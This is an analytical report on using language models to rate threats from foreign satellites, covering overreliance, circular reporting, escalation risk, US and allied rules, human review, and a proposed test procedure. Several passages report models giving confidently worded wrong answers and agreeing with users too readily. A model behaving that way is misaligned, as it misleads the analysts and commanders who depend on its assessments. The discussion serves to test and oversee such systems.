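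Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when reports that seem independent all come from the same source. The problem is much older than AI. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories that all came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up the story. German intelligence controlled access to him, so American analysts could not properly question him. The number of reports made his claims look much better supported than they were.

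AI can also cause this, because a model's output can later be mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose an analyst files the last report in the table without mentioning that a model was involved. A week later, a second analyst asks a model about satellite A. The model searches the files, retrieves the sentence "intelligence indicates that A is targeting B", and raises its rating. The second report then appears to confirm the first, although nobody has made a new observation.

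In the earlier example, mistaking two copies for independent reports raised the estimated chance of hostility from about 3% to about 21%. To avoid this mistake, an agency would have to record which observation each claim rests on, who made it and whether a model interpreted it. This is difficult because agencies often disguise a source to protect it, so two reports may describe the same intercepted message without their readers knowing.

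### Why people accept a confident answer

An analyst is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, but researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results or applying their own judgement, according to Defense One (2026). Some followed the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study published the next month found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence in what they already believe. An analyst who already suspected the Chinese ship could have been vulnerable to both effects, but the public accounts don't describe what the analyst thought beforehand.

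The wording of an assessment also affects how much people rely on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied expressions such as "I think" and "definitely" in five languages in *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages*. They found that models often used confident expressions in wrong answers and that the risk of overreliance was high in every language. People were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English, so an allied officer who reads a translated assessment may take it as firmer than its author intended.

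Neither Defense One's examples nor the language study involved intelligence analysts rating satellites. Analysts have training that ordinary participants lack, but it may not protect them from the same errors. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a former intelligence officer with US special operations units, raised this concern months before the ship incident.

Relying on a model isn't always a mistake, however. Suppose an analyst working alone is right about 70% of cases and a model is right about 85%. The analyst would do best to follow the model, unless there is some way to tell which answers are wrong. If the analyst overrules it in a random fifth of cases, accuracy falls to 82%:

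0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.82

General advice to be sceptical can therefore make decisions worse. Analysts need to know which answers to doubt, and a model whose answers all sound equally certain doesn't help them decide. They also need to keep looking for cases that don't fit the usual pattern, and Defense One quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them recognise these rare exceptions.

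### How a rating could cause a reaction in orbit

The following scenario is invented. It continues the case of satellites A and B and assumes that country X is only moving A to a new position.

On 4 March, country Y's commander reads that the threat from A is "high". A is then nearly two degrees west of B and drifting towards it. The commander could move B out of the way. If B also lowers its orbit by 10 kilometres, it will drift east as fast as A and stay the same distance ahead. This takes only 0.365 metres per second of delta-v, but B will be a degree out of position after about eight days. Its users will have to repoint their antennas or lose their connection, and the owner of the next satellite to the east will see B approaching without explanation.

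The commander might instead send an inspector, satellite C, to shadow A. If C is one degree west of A and lowers its orbit by 20 kilometres, it will drift twice as fast as A and catch up in about eight days. The burn changes C's velocity by roughly 0.73 metres per second.

X knows that A is harmless, and sees C, a foreign military satellite, set off after it within a day or so of A's burn. That timing is strong evidence that C is following A, stronger than any evidence Y had that A was heading for B. But X still can't tell whether C will take pictures or attack. If X's analysts ask a language model the same kind of question that Y's did, it may also answer "high".

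X might then stop A early or send it back. Y's analysts would see A change course as soon as C approached, and could conclude that X had something to hide. Both countries would be working from accurate tracking data. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

Y would also have lost its best chance to discover the original mistake. Before C moved, Y could have waited to see whether A drifted past B. If A now turns back, Y may believe it has prevented an attack. An analyst could then record the case as a correct warning, and a later model could be trained on that record.

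A mistaken assessment is more dangerous when it involves satellites used for nuclear warning or command. Some satellites in geostationary orbit detect the heat of missile launches, and others carry orders to nuclear forces. Some of the communications satellites also serve conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that a country might attack such a system to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and its opponent might interpret the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

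If B had such a role, missing an attack on it would do far more harm. A mistaken response would also do more harm, because X might think that Y was preparing for nuclear war. The threshold for responding depends on the ratio of these two harms, so Y should act at a lower probability of attack only if the harm from a missed attack rises by a larger factor. If both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same. Moving a missile-warning satellite could also weaken Y's view of launches when Y most needs it.

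Most suspicious approaches don't lead to anything like this. Russia's Luch satellite parked beside other operators' satellites for years without starting an armed conflict. In the scenario, X could stop the sequence by explaining where A was going, or Y could by asking. The danger is greatest when the two countries are already in a crisis, don't trust each other's explanations and think they have little time.

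### Which rules cover AI-assisted analysis

The best-known US rule on military AI, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons and doesn't cover a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report. The directive, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the ship incident, people would have decided to board and carried out the boarding, so an operation based on a false report could have met that central requirement.

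The rules on analysis are more general. Schuler explains that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. Directive 203's standards on sources and uncertainty also apply, whether or not an analyst uses AI. An agency could apply these rules to a satellite threat rating, but they don't specify what checks a rating must pass before a commander acts on it.

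CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. Different standards could be reasonable if riskier tasks had stricter checks. But when a report passes from one organisation to another, as this one apparently did from a Pacific command to forces in the Middle East, its new readers may not know what checks the first organisation made.

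A US framework issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, which the three senators criticised. Even under that rule, an agency could argue that a report was not based "solely" on AI because an analyst had been involved. A stronger rule would require agencies to label any judgement that came from a model and link to the evidence behind it.

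More people are getting access to these systems. A memo announcing the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy promised leading models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks, and a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies involved. The stated purposes include improving "situational understanding" and supporting decisions in complex operations. Rating the threat from a foreign satellite would fit these purposes.

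Allied rules also cover analysis but leave much to each organisation. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on principles for using AI in defence, including accountability, traceability and reliability. In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a more detailed policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which covers AI across the department, not only weapons. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

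In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This leaves open how much of the intelligence behind such a decision may come from AI. After CNN's story, Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that the two countries could cooperate on managing such risks without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Feng's article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which had an obvious interest in an American mistake, but the suggestion is practical. In the scenario above, X and Y would benefit from a way to ask each other about a manoeuvre, even if neither revealed how it had produced its rating.

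### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for moving quickly. When he announced the January strategy, he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials say that the United States must not fall behind, because China or another adversary might use AI to gain an advantage in a war. The case for speed has some merit, because slow analysis can also cost lives, and an agency that bans a tool until it is perfect learns little about where it fails. Analysts may also turn to unapproved tools if the approved ones are too limited.

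The three senators asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and a US strike in Minab, Iran. According to press reports, an AI targeting system used in the Minab strike had relied on outdated geographical data. The senators also want to know whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed. An inquiry could establish facts that CNN couldn't, including which chatbot the analyst used and what the ship was carrying.

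The two reported failures call for different remedies. A reviewer can check for invented or misread details by comparing the model's answer with the source, but an answer that matches an outdated source may still be wrong. A satellite rating could fail in either way, since the model might misread an accurate orbit or correctly interpret one that the satellite left two days earlier.

The senators wrote that tradecraft rules should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", but no agency can keep every error out of its reports, with or without AI. A more realistic aim is to catch errors before anyone acts on them, with the strictest checks on reports that could lead to the use of force.

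Not every task needs the speed that Hegseth wants, either. A cargo ship takes days to cross a region, and satellite A takes even longer to reach B, so an analyst could write a first draft with AI in minutes and still leave plenty of time for someone else to check it. The case for speed is stronger for a satellite in low orbit that might reach its target within hours.

### What human review needs

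Human reviewers did catch the mistake about the Chinese ship, but very late, and the public accounts don't explain what made officials look again. The system may be safer than it appears if a routine check caught the error, but if someone just happened to have doubts, the next error could get through.

A reviewer adds little by reading only the model's explanation. In the earlier example, a system flagged 1,080 out of 10,000 approaches, of which 90 were hostile and 990 harmless. Suppose a reviewer sees only the system's well-written reasons and approves 95% of both kinds. The chance that an approved flag is hostile stays at about 8%. Now suppose a second reviewer examines separate evidence, and approves 80% of the hostile cases but only 10% of the harmless ones. This leaves 72 hostile cases and 99 harmless ones:

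72 / (72 + 99) ≈ 42%

That is a large improvement, but the second reviewer has also dismissed 18 hostile approaches. An agency that counts only the false alarms its reviewers catch will miss these errors. It could put dismissed cases on a watch list instead of closing them.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors, a quarter will get past both when their misses are independent, but half will get through when they read the same summary and miss the same errors. The same applies to a second language model that checks the first. One way to make reviewers' judgments more independent is to have them write down their own estimates before they see the model's rating.

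Direct access to the original data has stopped dangerous mistakes before. On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of North American air defence displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Interceptor aircraft took off. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar warning sites, which had detected no missiles, and recognised the alarm as false within minutes.

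A reviewer can also ask how likely the evidence would be if the threat were real, as Bayes' rule requires. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. His superiors could not have counted on every officer to reason as he did.

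Even good data may not help people under extreme pressure. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had wrongly classified as a missile, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Requiring a human to approve each attack doesn't achieve much if that person has no time to check the machine's assessment.

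Workload can have the same effect. An officer who has to review 120 satellite alerts in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that a satellite moved, but hardly enough to read the original reports, check whether they share a source and consider other explanations. The agency would do better to let most alerts lead only to more tracking, and save a full review for the few that might lead to a manoeuvre or a military alert.

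The reviewer also needs clearance to see secret sources and the authority to delay an operation. Someone who can read only the finished report can't discover that two of its sources are the same intercepted message. A junior officer who discovers this after aircraft have taken off may find it hard to speak up, so the review should happen before the commander commits forces.

Someone could in principle have inspected the ship's cargo, but a reviewer has no such way to check satellite A's purpose while it is still drifting towards B. The review form therefore needs a "purpose unknown" option, with a date for the next look at the evidence. Without that option, the reviewer can only approve or reject the word "high" and will have to guess too.

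## How to test a threat-rating system before use

A reviewer with four minutes for each satellite alert needs to know beforehand which of the system's answers to doubt. An agency can learn this only by testing the system, and the results should also determine what commanders may use it for. The US military has detailed rules for testing AI, but the main ones don't cover language models, so testers have to adapt guidance for other kinds of AI and fill the remaining gaps themselves.

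### What official guidance covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for testing AI systems under realistic operating conditions. It doesn't apply to generative AI, but the department plans to update it when test methods mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also leaves generative AI to later editions. The department says the office behind the guidebook doesn't yet have a formally approved policy on testing AI.

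Both documents still contain useful principles. The guidebook explains that nobody can test such systems exhaustively because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter the outputs, and developers keep changing the configuration. It recommends involving testers early and writing testable requirements.

One official document does address generative AI. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit from the Pentagon's chief AI office, with a guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a task and 33 extra tools for the technology's particular risks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office is now called the Super Intelligence Office and that its website names only its two most senior officials. This makes it hard for outsiders to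 find out who is responsible for a particular system.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027 and to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The depth of each assessment will depend on the risk of the use. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions, so a tool for a few dozen satellite analysts could fall outside the 2028 deadline even if its errors were serious. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* calls for testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host on classified systems.

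*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the conditions that a military test of a language model should vary, such as the user's experience and the quality of the documents. Jensen and colleagues recommend ways to test models on questions without a correct answer.

### Seven steps

The table combines this guidance with new proposals. All the passing results are proposals, which an agency would have to adjust to its own risks.

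| Step | Failure it detects | Passing result | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the forecast | Ratings that nobody can check, or that people use for untested purposes | Two analysts agree on whether the forecast event happened in at least 48 of 50 past cases | Screening of uses: CDAO. Form of the forecast: adapted from Stebbins and colleagues |
| 2. Check the orbital figures | Errors in arithmetic, units, dates or identity | Every figure matches physics software to within the tracking error | New proposal |
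| 3. Test on hidden cases, alongside analysts | Memorised answers, or results worse than current practice | Analysts make less costly errors with the system than without it | Hidden cases: Department of Defense manual. Comparison: O’Brien |
| 4. Separate false alarms from missed threats | A good overall score that hides dangerous errors | The errors cost less than those of never raising an alarm or always raising one | Study of consequences: Department of Defense manual. Cost rule: new proposal |
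| 5. Check calibration and abstention | Overconfidence and guessing | Probabilities match outcomes, allowing for chance, and the system abstains when evidence is missing | Abstention: O’Brien. Calibration test: new proposal |
| 6. Change the prompt | Answers that depend on wording or copied reports | The answer changes only when the evidence justifies it | Jensen and colleagues, O’Brien. Rules for reports: new proposal |
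| 7. Run in parallel, then monitor | Failures that appear only in live work or after an update | Earlier results hold on live cases and after every change | Continued testing: Department of Defense manual. Trial without action: new proposal |

### Defining the use and the forecast

Country Y might allow its system only to help decide which satellites in the geostationary ring need more telescope time. A successful test for that purpose would not justify using the system to order a military alert. Nor would it justify using the system in low Earth orbit, where satellites move differently and a warning may leave only hours to respond.

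A rating of "high" for satellite A can be tested once it is restated as a forecast, such as "There is a 15% chance that A will stay within 50 km of B for at least 48 hours before 3 April." This gives an event, a time window and a probability. The forecast also has to specify which tracking data will settle the outcome. Two trackers put Cosmos 2614's pass at 13 km and 43 km from its neighbour, so if the limit were 20 km, the event would have happened according to one tracker but not the other.

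Before a model is involved, two analysts can separately apply the definition to 50 past tracks. If they disagree on more than two, the definition needs revising.

Officers may still want a short label. Y could define "high" as at least a 5% chance of interference with a critical satellite within 30 days, and have ordinary software apply that rule to the model's probabilities. Two offices with the same probabilities would then get the same label. The probability of interference would remain hard to check, because outsiders may not notice jamming or eavesdropping. Most of the test should therefore use events that trackers can observe.

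### Checking the orbital figures

Testers should run the same tracking data through physics software and compare the results with every figure in the model's final answer. For satellite A, the answer should include a drift of about 0.13 degrees a day and an arrival in 15 or 16 days. Checking only the calculations that the model requested from its tools would miss cases where it received a correct result and copied it wrongly. If the model confuses metres with kilometres, it should fail even if its forecast looks sensible.

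The tests should also include bad data. The Department of Defense manual mentions fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program large numbers of faulty or random inputs to see how it fails. For a threat-rating system, testers could supply a two-week-old orbit, swap two satellites' identification numbers or delete a day of tracking data. The system should detect the problem or decline to answer.

Some figures are correct but misleading, such as the tiny delta-v from comparing Cosmos 2612's orbits only at the start and end of a week. A system that reports such a figure without labelling it a minimum should fail the test.

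Testers can also reverse A's drift so that A moves away from B. The model's forecast chance of a long stay beside B within 30 days should then fall sharply. If it hardly changes, the model is probably basing its forecast on the written reports and ignoring the orbit.

### Building the test set

Cases with a known purpose are scarce, but country Y already has some because it knows why its own satellites moved and can ask its allies about theirs. Testers can take the tracking data that outside observers collected on those satellites, hide the owner's name and ask the system what each satellite was doing. This would provide many test cases of relocation and perhaps some of inspection. However, a rival's operators may fly their satellites differently.

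Commercial servicing missions are harder test cases. In April 2021 the American servicing craft MEV-2 docked with Intelsat 10-02, a working communications satellite, under a contract with the satellite's owner. MEV-2's approach would have looked much like an attempt to seize the satellite.

Testers have to simulate physical attacks, because no country is known to have physically attacked another's satellite. Former satellite operators should help design these attacks and make them look harmless, for example by announcing a repair mission first. Testers should report results on simulated attacks separately from results on real manoeuvres. The test set also needs far more routine activity than AstroMind, which has two station-keeping scenarios.

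Every report in a test case must date from before the outcome. An article about a successful refuelling would reveal the outcome, and so might a later correction to an earlier article. The case may also have been in the model's training data, and removing the name "MEV-2" doesn't help much if the date and position still identify the satellite. The main test should therefore use manoeuvres from after the model's training ended. For older cases, testers can ask the model to name the disguised satellites and discard any case in which it names one correctly.

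The Department of Defense manual requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no cases with the training data and that developers never see. If developers knew the cases, they could adjust a prompt until the system passed them, without improving its performance on new ones. The set must also include unfamiliar situations and allow for erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time.

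### Putting analysts on the same cases

Trained analysts should assess the same cases, with the same reports and deadline. O'Brien suggests measuring users' success and speed with and without the language model. Y should also score the system alone, but the most important result is how well analysts perform with it, because Y would have analysts use it. A system that is more accurate than the analysts could still make their work worse if they accept its errors and overrule its correct answers.

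A case-by-case comparison is the most informative. Suppose that, over 200 cases, access to the system corrects 15 of the analysts' mistakes and causes 5 new ones. If the system made no overall difference to accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A split of 6 to 2 has the same ratio, but one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so it would be weak evidence of improvement.

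The analysts may disagree. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for their nuclear benchmark, partly because experts can differ so sharply that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them, but they call for a human baseline in future work. If half of Y's analysts rate a case "medium" and half "high", testers should report the split and reconsider the definitions rather than mark either answer wrong.

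### Weighing false alarms against missed threats

The next table compares two invented systems on 250 approaches, 200 harmless and 50 hostile. Each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and each missed threat as a loss of 20, as in the earlier example of when a response is worthwhile.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 205 (82%) | 205 (82%) |
| False alarms, out of 200 harmless approaches | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
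| Missed threats, out of 50 hostile approaches | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) |
| Cost of errors in the test | 140 | 710 |
| Cost per 10,000 approaches, if 10 are hostile | 2,018 | 640 |

Both systems are 82% accurate, but P raises four times as many false alarms as Q, and Q misses seven times as many threats as P. In the test, P's errors do far less harm than Q's. Hostile approaches may be much rarer in orbit, and P's errors would then do about three times as much harm as Q's. Given these error rates and the harm assigned to each type of error, P is the better choice only if more than about 1 approach in 80 is hostile.

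Neither system passes if only 1 approach in 1,000 is hostile, because Country Y would lose less by ignoring every approach. It would miss all 10 threats, but its total loss would be only 200 units. Comparing P and Q only with each other would not show this, so the standard for passing also takes into account the loss from never raising an alarm.

The result changes again if a flag leads only to more telescope time. A false alarm then does so little harm that a missed threat might be 2,000 times as harmful. Per 10,000 approaches, P's errors would do about 4,000 units of harm, compared with 14,500 for Q, 20,000 for ignoring every approach and about 10,000 for always raising an alarm. P would therefore pass for directing telescopes but fail for a more disruptive response, even though its answers are the same in both cases.

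The weight given to each kind of error is a judgement, and the officers responsible for the response should set it before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise they could easily choose weights that favour the system the agency already wants. Testers should repeat the calculation with several weights and base rates, and show where the preferred choice changes.

### How many cases are enough

A small test can't show that a false alarm is very rare. If a system has a false alarm rate of r, the chance that it raises none in n independent harmless cases is

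(1 − r)ⁿ

If a system raises no false alarms in a test of n harmless cases, the usual 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n. At that rate, the system would have a 5% chance of completing the test without a false alarm. AstroMind has 92 threat questions. If a system raised no false alarms in 92 harmless cases, its true rate could still be about 3%, or some 33 false alarms in 1,000 assessments of harmless satellites.

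A tester needs about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If there is one false alarm, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a system that assessed 20,000 harmless manoeuvres a year would produce 20 false alarms a year.

The same arithmetic applies to missed threats, for which there are fewer cases. A system that detects all 20 simulated attacks in a test could still miss up to 14% of similar attacks. It could miss many more real ones if the simulations were unrealistic.

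Related cases provide less information than their number suggests. A common adjustment divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If 92 cases come in groups of five and ρ is 0.5, they are worth only about 31 independent cases. With no false alarms, the upper limit rises from about 3% to about 10%. For the same reason, 30 daily assessments of one drifting satellite are nowhere near 30 independent tests.

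### Calibration and the right to abstain

Testers should compare the system's probabilities with what happened, using the measures of calibration described earlier. If the system gives 100 events a 15% chance each, between 8 and 22 of them should usually happen. A count of 40 would show that the system underestimates the risk, and a count of 2 would show that it overestimates the risk.

Very low probabilities are harder to check. Suppose the system gives 100 satellites a 1% chance each of interfering with a neighbour, and none does. That result is consistent with a true chance of 0.1%, 1% or nearly 3%. Users should therefore avoid decisions that depend on the difference between such small numbers until they have thousands of outcomes.

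The system must also be allowed to answer that the evidence is insufficient. O'Brien advises including questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents, for which "I don't know" is a correct reply. O'Brien also suggests prompts containing a false statement that the model has to contradict, since training can make models agree with users too readily. For satellite A, an analyst might write that it has a robotic arm, although the trade magazine reported only that A's manufacturer had built another satellite with one. A system that repeats the error should fail. If the analyst asks on 4 March what A's purpose is, "too early to tell" should count as correct.

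Abstention can also make a weak system look good. In a test with 200 harmless and 50 hostile cases, a system might rate 200 of the 250 cases and get 190 right, or 95%. But if 30 of the 50 cases it skipped were hostile, it would have failed to rate most of the threats. Testers should report abstentions separately for hostile and harmless cases. In live use, an analyst should take over each unanswered case.

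### Changing the prompt

Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the options, adding "None of the above" and varying the countries. They also advise reporting refusals and failed answers, and giving each scenario equal weight so that one with many versions doesn't dominate the result. O'Brien suggests asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it.

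Some changes in an answer are justified, since a model that ignored new evidence would be consistent but useless. The testers should write down in advance how the answer should change, if at all, for each change in the input, as in this table for satellite A.

| Change | Justified response |
|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt 20 times | Small differences that don't alter the recommended action |
| Reword the prompt or reorder the options | No more change than repetition causes |
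| Remove one of three copies of a report | No change |
| Contradict the anonymous post that A is "hunting" B | Little change, because the post deserved little weight |
| Remove all the tracking data | Much lower analytic confidence, or no rating |
| Add a reliable observation that A has stopped one degree short of B | A much lower chance of a long stay beside B |
| Replace country X with country Z | A change no larger than the two countries' records support |

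The last row needs a calculation. Suppose that, in comparable situations, X's satellites have stopped beside other countries' satellites three times as often as Z's. If the chance for X's satellite is 15%, dividing the odds by three gives about 6% for an identical satellite of Z's, so a fall of that size is justified. If the rating falls to 1%, the country's name is influencing it more than the record supports. If the rating doesn't change, the model is not using relevant evidence.

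Testers should apply the same method to reports, removing each one in turn to see which changes the probability most. If that report is an anonymous post, the rating is unreliable, even if the system passes every other test.

### Running alongside analysts

After these tests, country Y should run the system on live data for a period without acting on its output. The country should record the system's forecasts and have analysts write their own without seeing them. The live run can reveal practical failures that prepared cases miss, such as late data or a search tool that retrieves the wrong reports.

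Acting on the forecasts would also spoil the test, because it could change the outcome. In the earlier scenario, for example, A might turn back because Y had sent an inspector. Analysts will still act on their own judgement, so testers should set aside any case where Y's response might have changed what happened.

If the system assesses 20 new harmless manoeuvres a week, it will have assessed 300 after 15 weeks and 3,000 after almost three years. A trial of a few months can therefore support using the system for responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, but it can't show that false alarms are rare enough for a military alert.

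Testing has to continue once the system is in use, as the Department of Defense manual requires for the systems it covers. Y should decide in advance when to suspend the system. If earlier tests suggest a false alarm rate of 3%, Y should expect about three false alarms in 100 harmless cases. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1 time in 100, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for suspending the system and investigating.

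O'Brien advises keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test as the system changes. Y should retest whenever the model, prompt, document collection, search tool or orbit software changes, because any of these changes could alter the ratings. Some companies update a model without changing its name, so Y's contract should require a fixed version and notice of any replacement.

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that no central evaluation can cover every changing mission, so operators have to check quality themselves. It says the best tool for this is careful prompt writing by subject experts. That is sensible for exploring a new problem, but an analyst who rewrites the prompt for a threat rating is no longer using the system that the testers approved. The new prompt should go through at least the automated tests before anyone relies on its ratings.

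### When nobody learns the purpose

Many test cases will never have a confirmed answer. Leaving them out would make the results look more certain than they are, because unexplained manoeuvres may differ from explained ones. Treating them all as harmless would count any correct warnings about them as false alarms.

Testers can instead report a range for the share of flags that were false alarms. Suppose a system flags 30 approaches, and later evidence shows that 12 were harmless and 3 hostile, while 15 remain unexplained. The share of false alarms is 40% if all 15 were hostile and 90% if all were harmless. This range is wide, but the evidence doesn't support a narrower one, so it would be worth some effort to find out more about the 15 unexplained cases.

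Testers can run some checks without knowing a satellite's purpose. They can use tracking data to establish whether one satellite stopped near another, check whether the model's orbital figures are right, and see whether its answer changes when they reword the prompt. A system that fails these tests is unfit for use, but passing them doesn't show that it can recognise hostile intent.

A panel of experts can provide provisional labels for the remaining cases. The experts should label the cases separately at first, and testers should publish how often the experts agree. A model's score against these labels measures its agreement with the panel, which may be wrong.

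### Measuring compliance with Directive 203

Reviewers can also judge how well a rating presents its evidence, even if they never learn whether it was right. Directive 203 has nine tradecraft standards for this. The military had ways of applying them to human analysts' work before it had language models. In 2023 the DoD Inspector General found that US Cyber Command and intelligence organisations in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps each had a programme to implement the directive.

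It is less clear that such reviews measure the quality of analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the optimism about the directive, including that evaluators can apply the standards consistently and that high scores go with good reasoning. In one experiment, 15 people used criteria based on the directive to score 64 reports on hypothetical problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but the combined ratings of a group were much more reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

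*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turns the nine standards into a checklist for AI systems. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, derives more specific tests from two of them. An AI tool should cite documents the analyst can open, show which words come directly from a source, and keep facts separate from interpretations. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why that alternative is weaker.

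McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a driver who ran stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says only that the person drove "evasively" replaces the facts with an interpretation. For satellite A, the equivalent mistake would be to write "began hunting B" instead of "lowered its orbit by 10 kilometres". McMahon also expects the tool to revise its conclusions if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

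These criteria describe what to measure, but they aren't results. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents an open research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing, who ask how to verify that a language model follows the directive.

Country Y could start by having three raters check every factual claim in 100 ratings against its source. Any invented source should fail the system. The raters could also count missing alternatives and interpretations that the system presents as facts. But they couldn't score all nine standards from the text, because one requires accurate judgements. A rating can cite every source, discuss every alternative and still be wrong, so a good compliance score can't replace the tests on hidden cases.

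### Whether validation takes too long

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy prioritises speed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill also has a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Officers who want to move quickly have a serious argument against full validation. Country Y would need almost three years to show that false alarms occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and developers would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

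Most of the procedure is much faster. Running 250 cases in six wordings, with 20 repetitions of each wording, produces 30,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number that Jensen and colleagues collected. Software can collect the answers and check the orbital figures, so Y can repeat those tests whenever the model changes. The comparison with analysts takes longer, but Y can reuse the analysts' answers on cases that the new model hasn't seen in training.

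Y can't speed up the measurement of rare errors in the same way, but it can limit what the system does in the meantime. A system that has passed the quick tests could direct telescopes, where a mistake does little harm and Y can easily reverse it. After about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm, Y could let it prompt a review of whether to move a satellite. No rating from a model should be enough on its own to put forces on alert, because even 3,000 peacetime cases without a false alarm are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a war.

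An emergency may leave too little time to complete these stages. If a satellite in low orbit could reach its target within hours, a commander might reasonably want to see an untested rating, since ignoring it could also be a mistake. The rating should carry a clear warning that nobody has validated it for this use, and the commander should have separate evidence before using force.

Testing can also help the military adopt AI sooner. According to the GAO, the Pentagon reasons that trustworthy systems overcome users' hesitation. A staff shortage causes part of the delay in adoption. In February 2026 the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department at that time.
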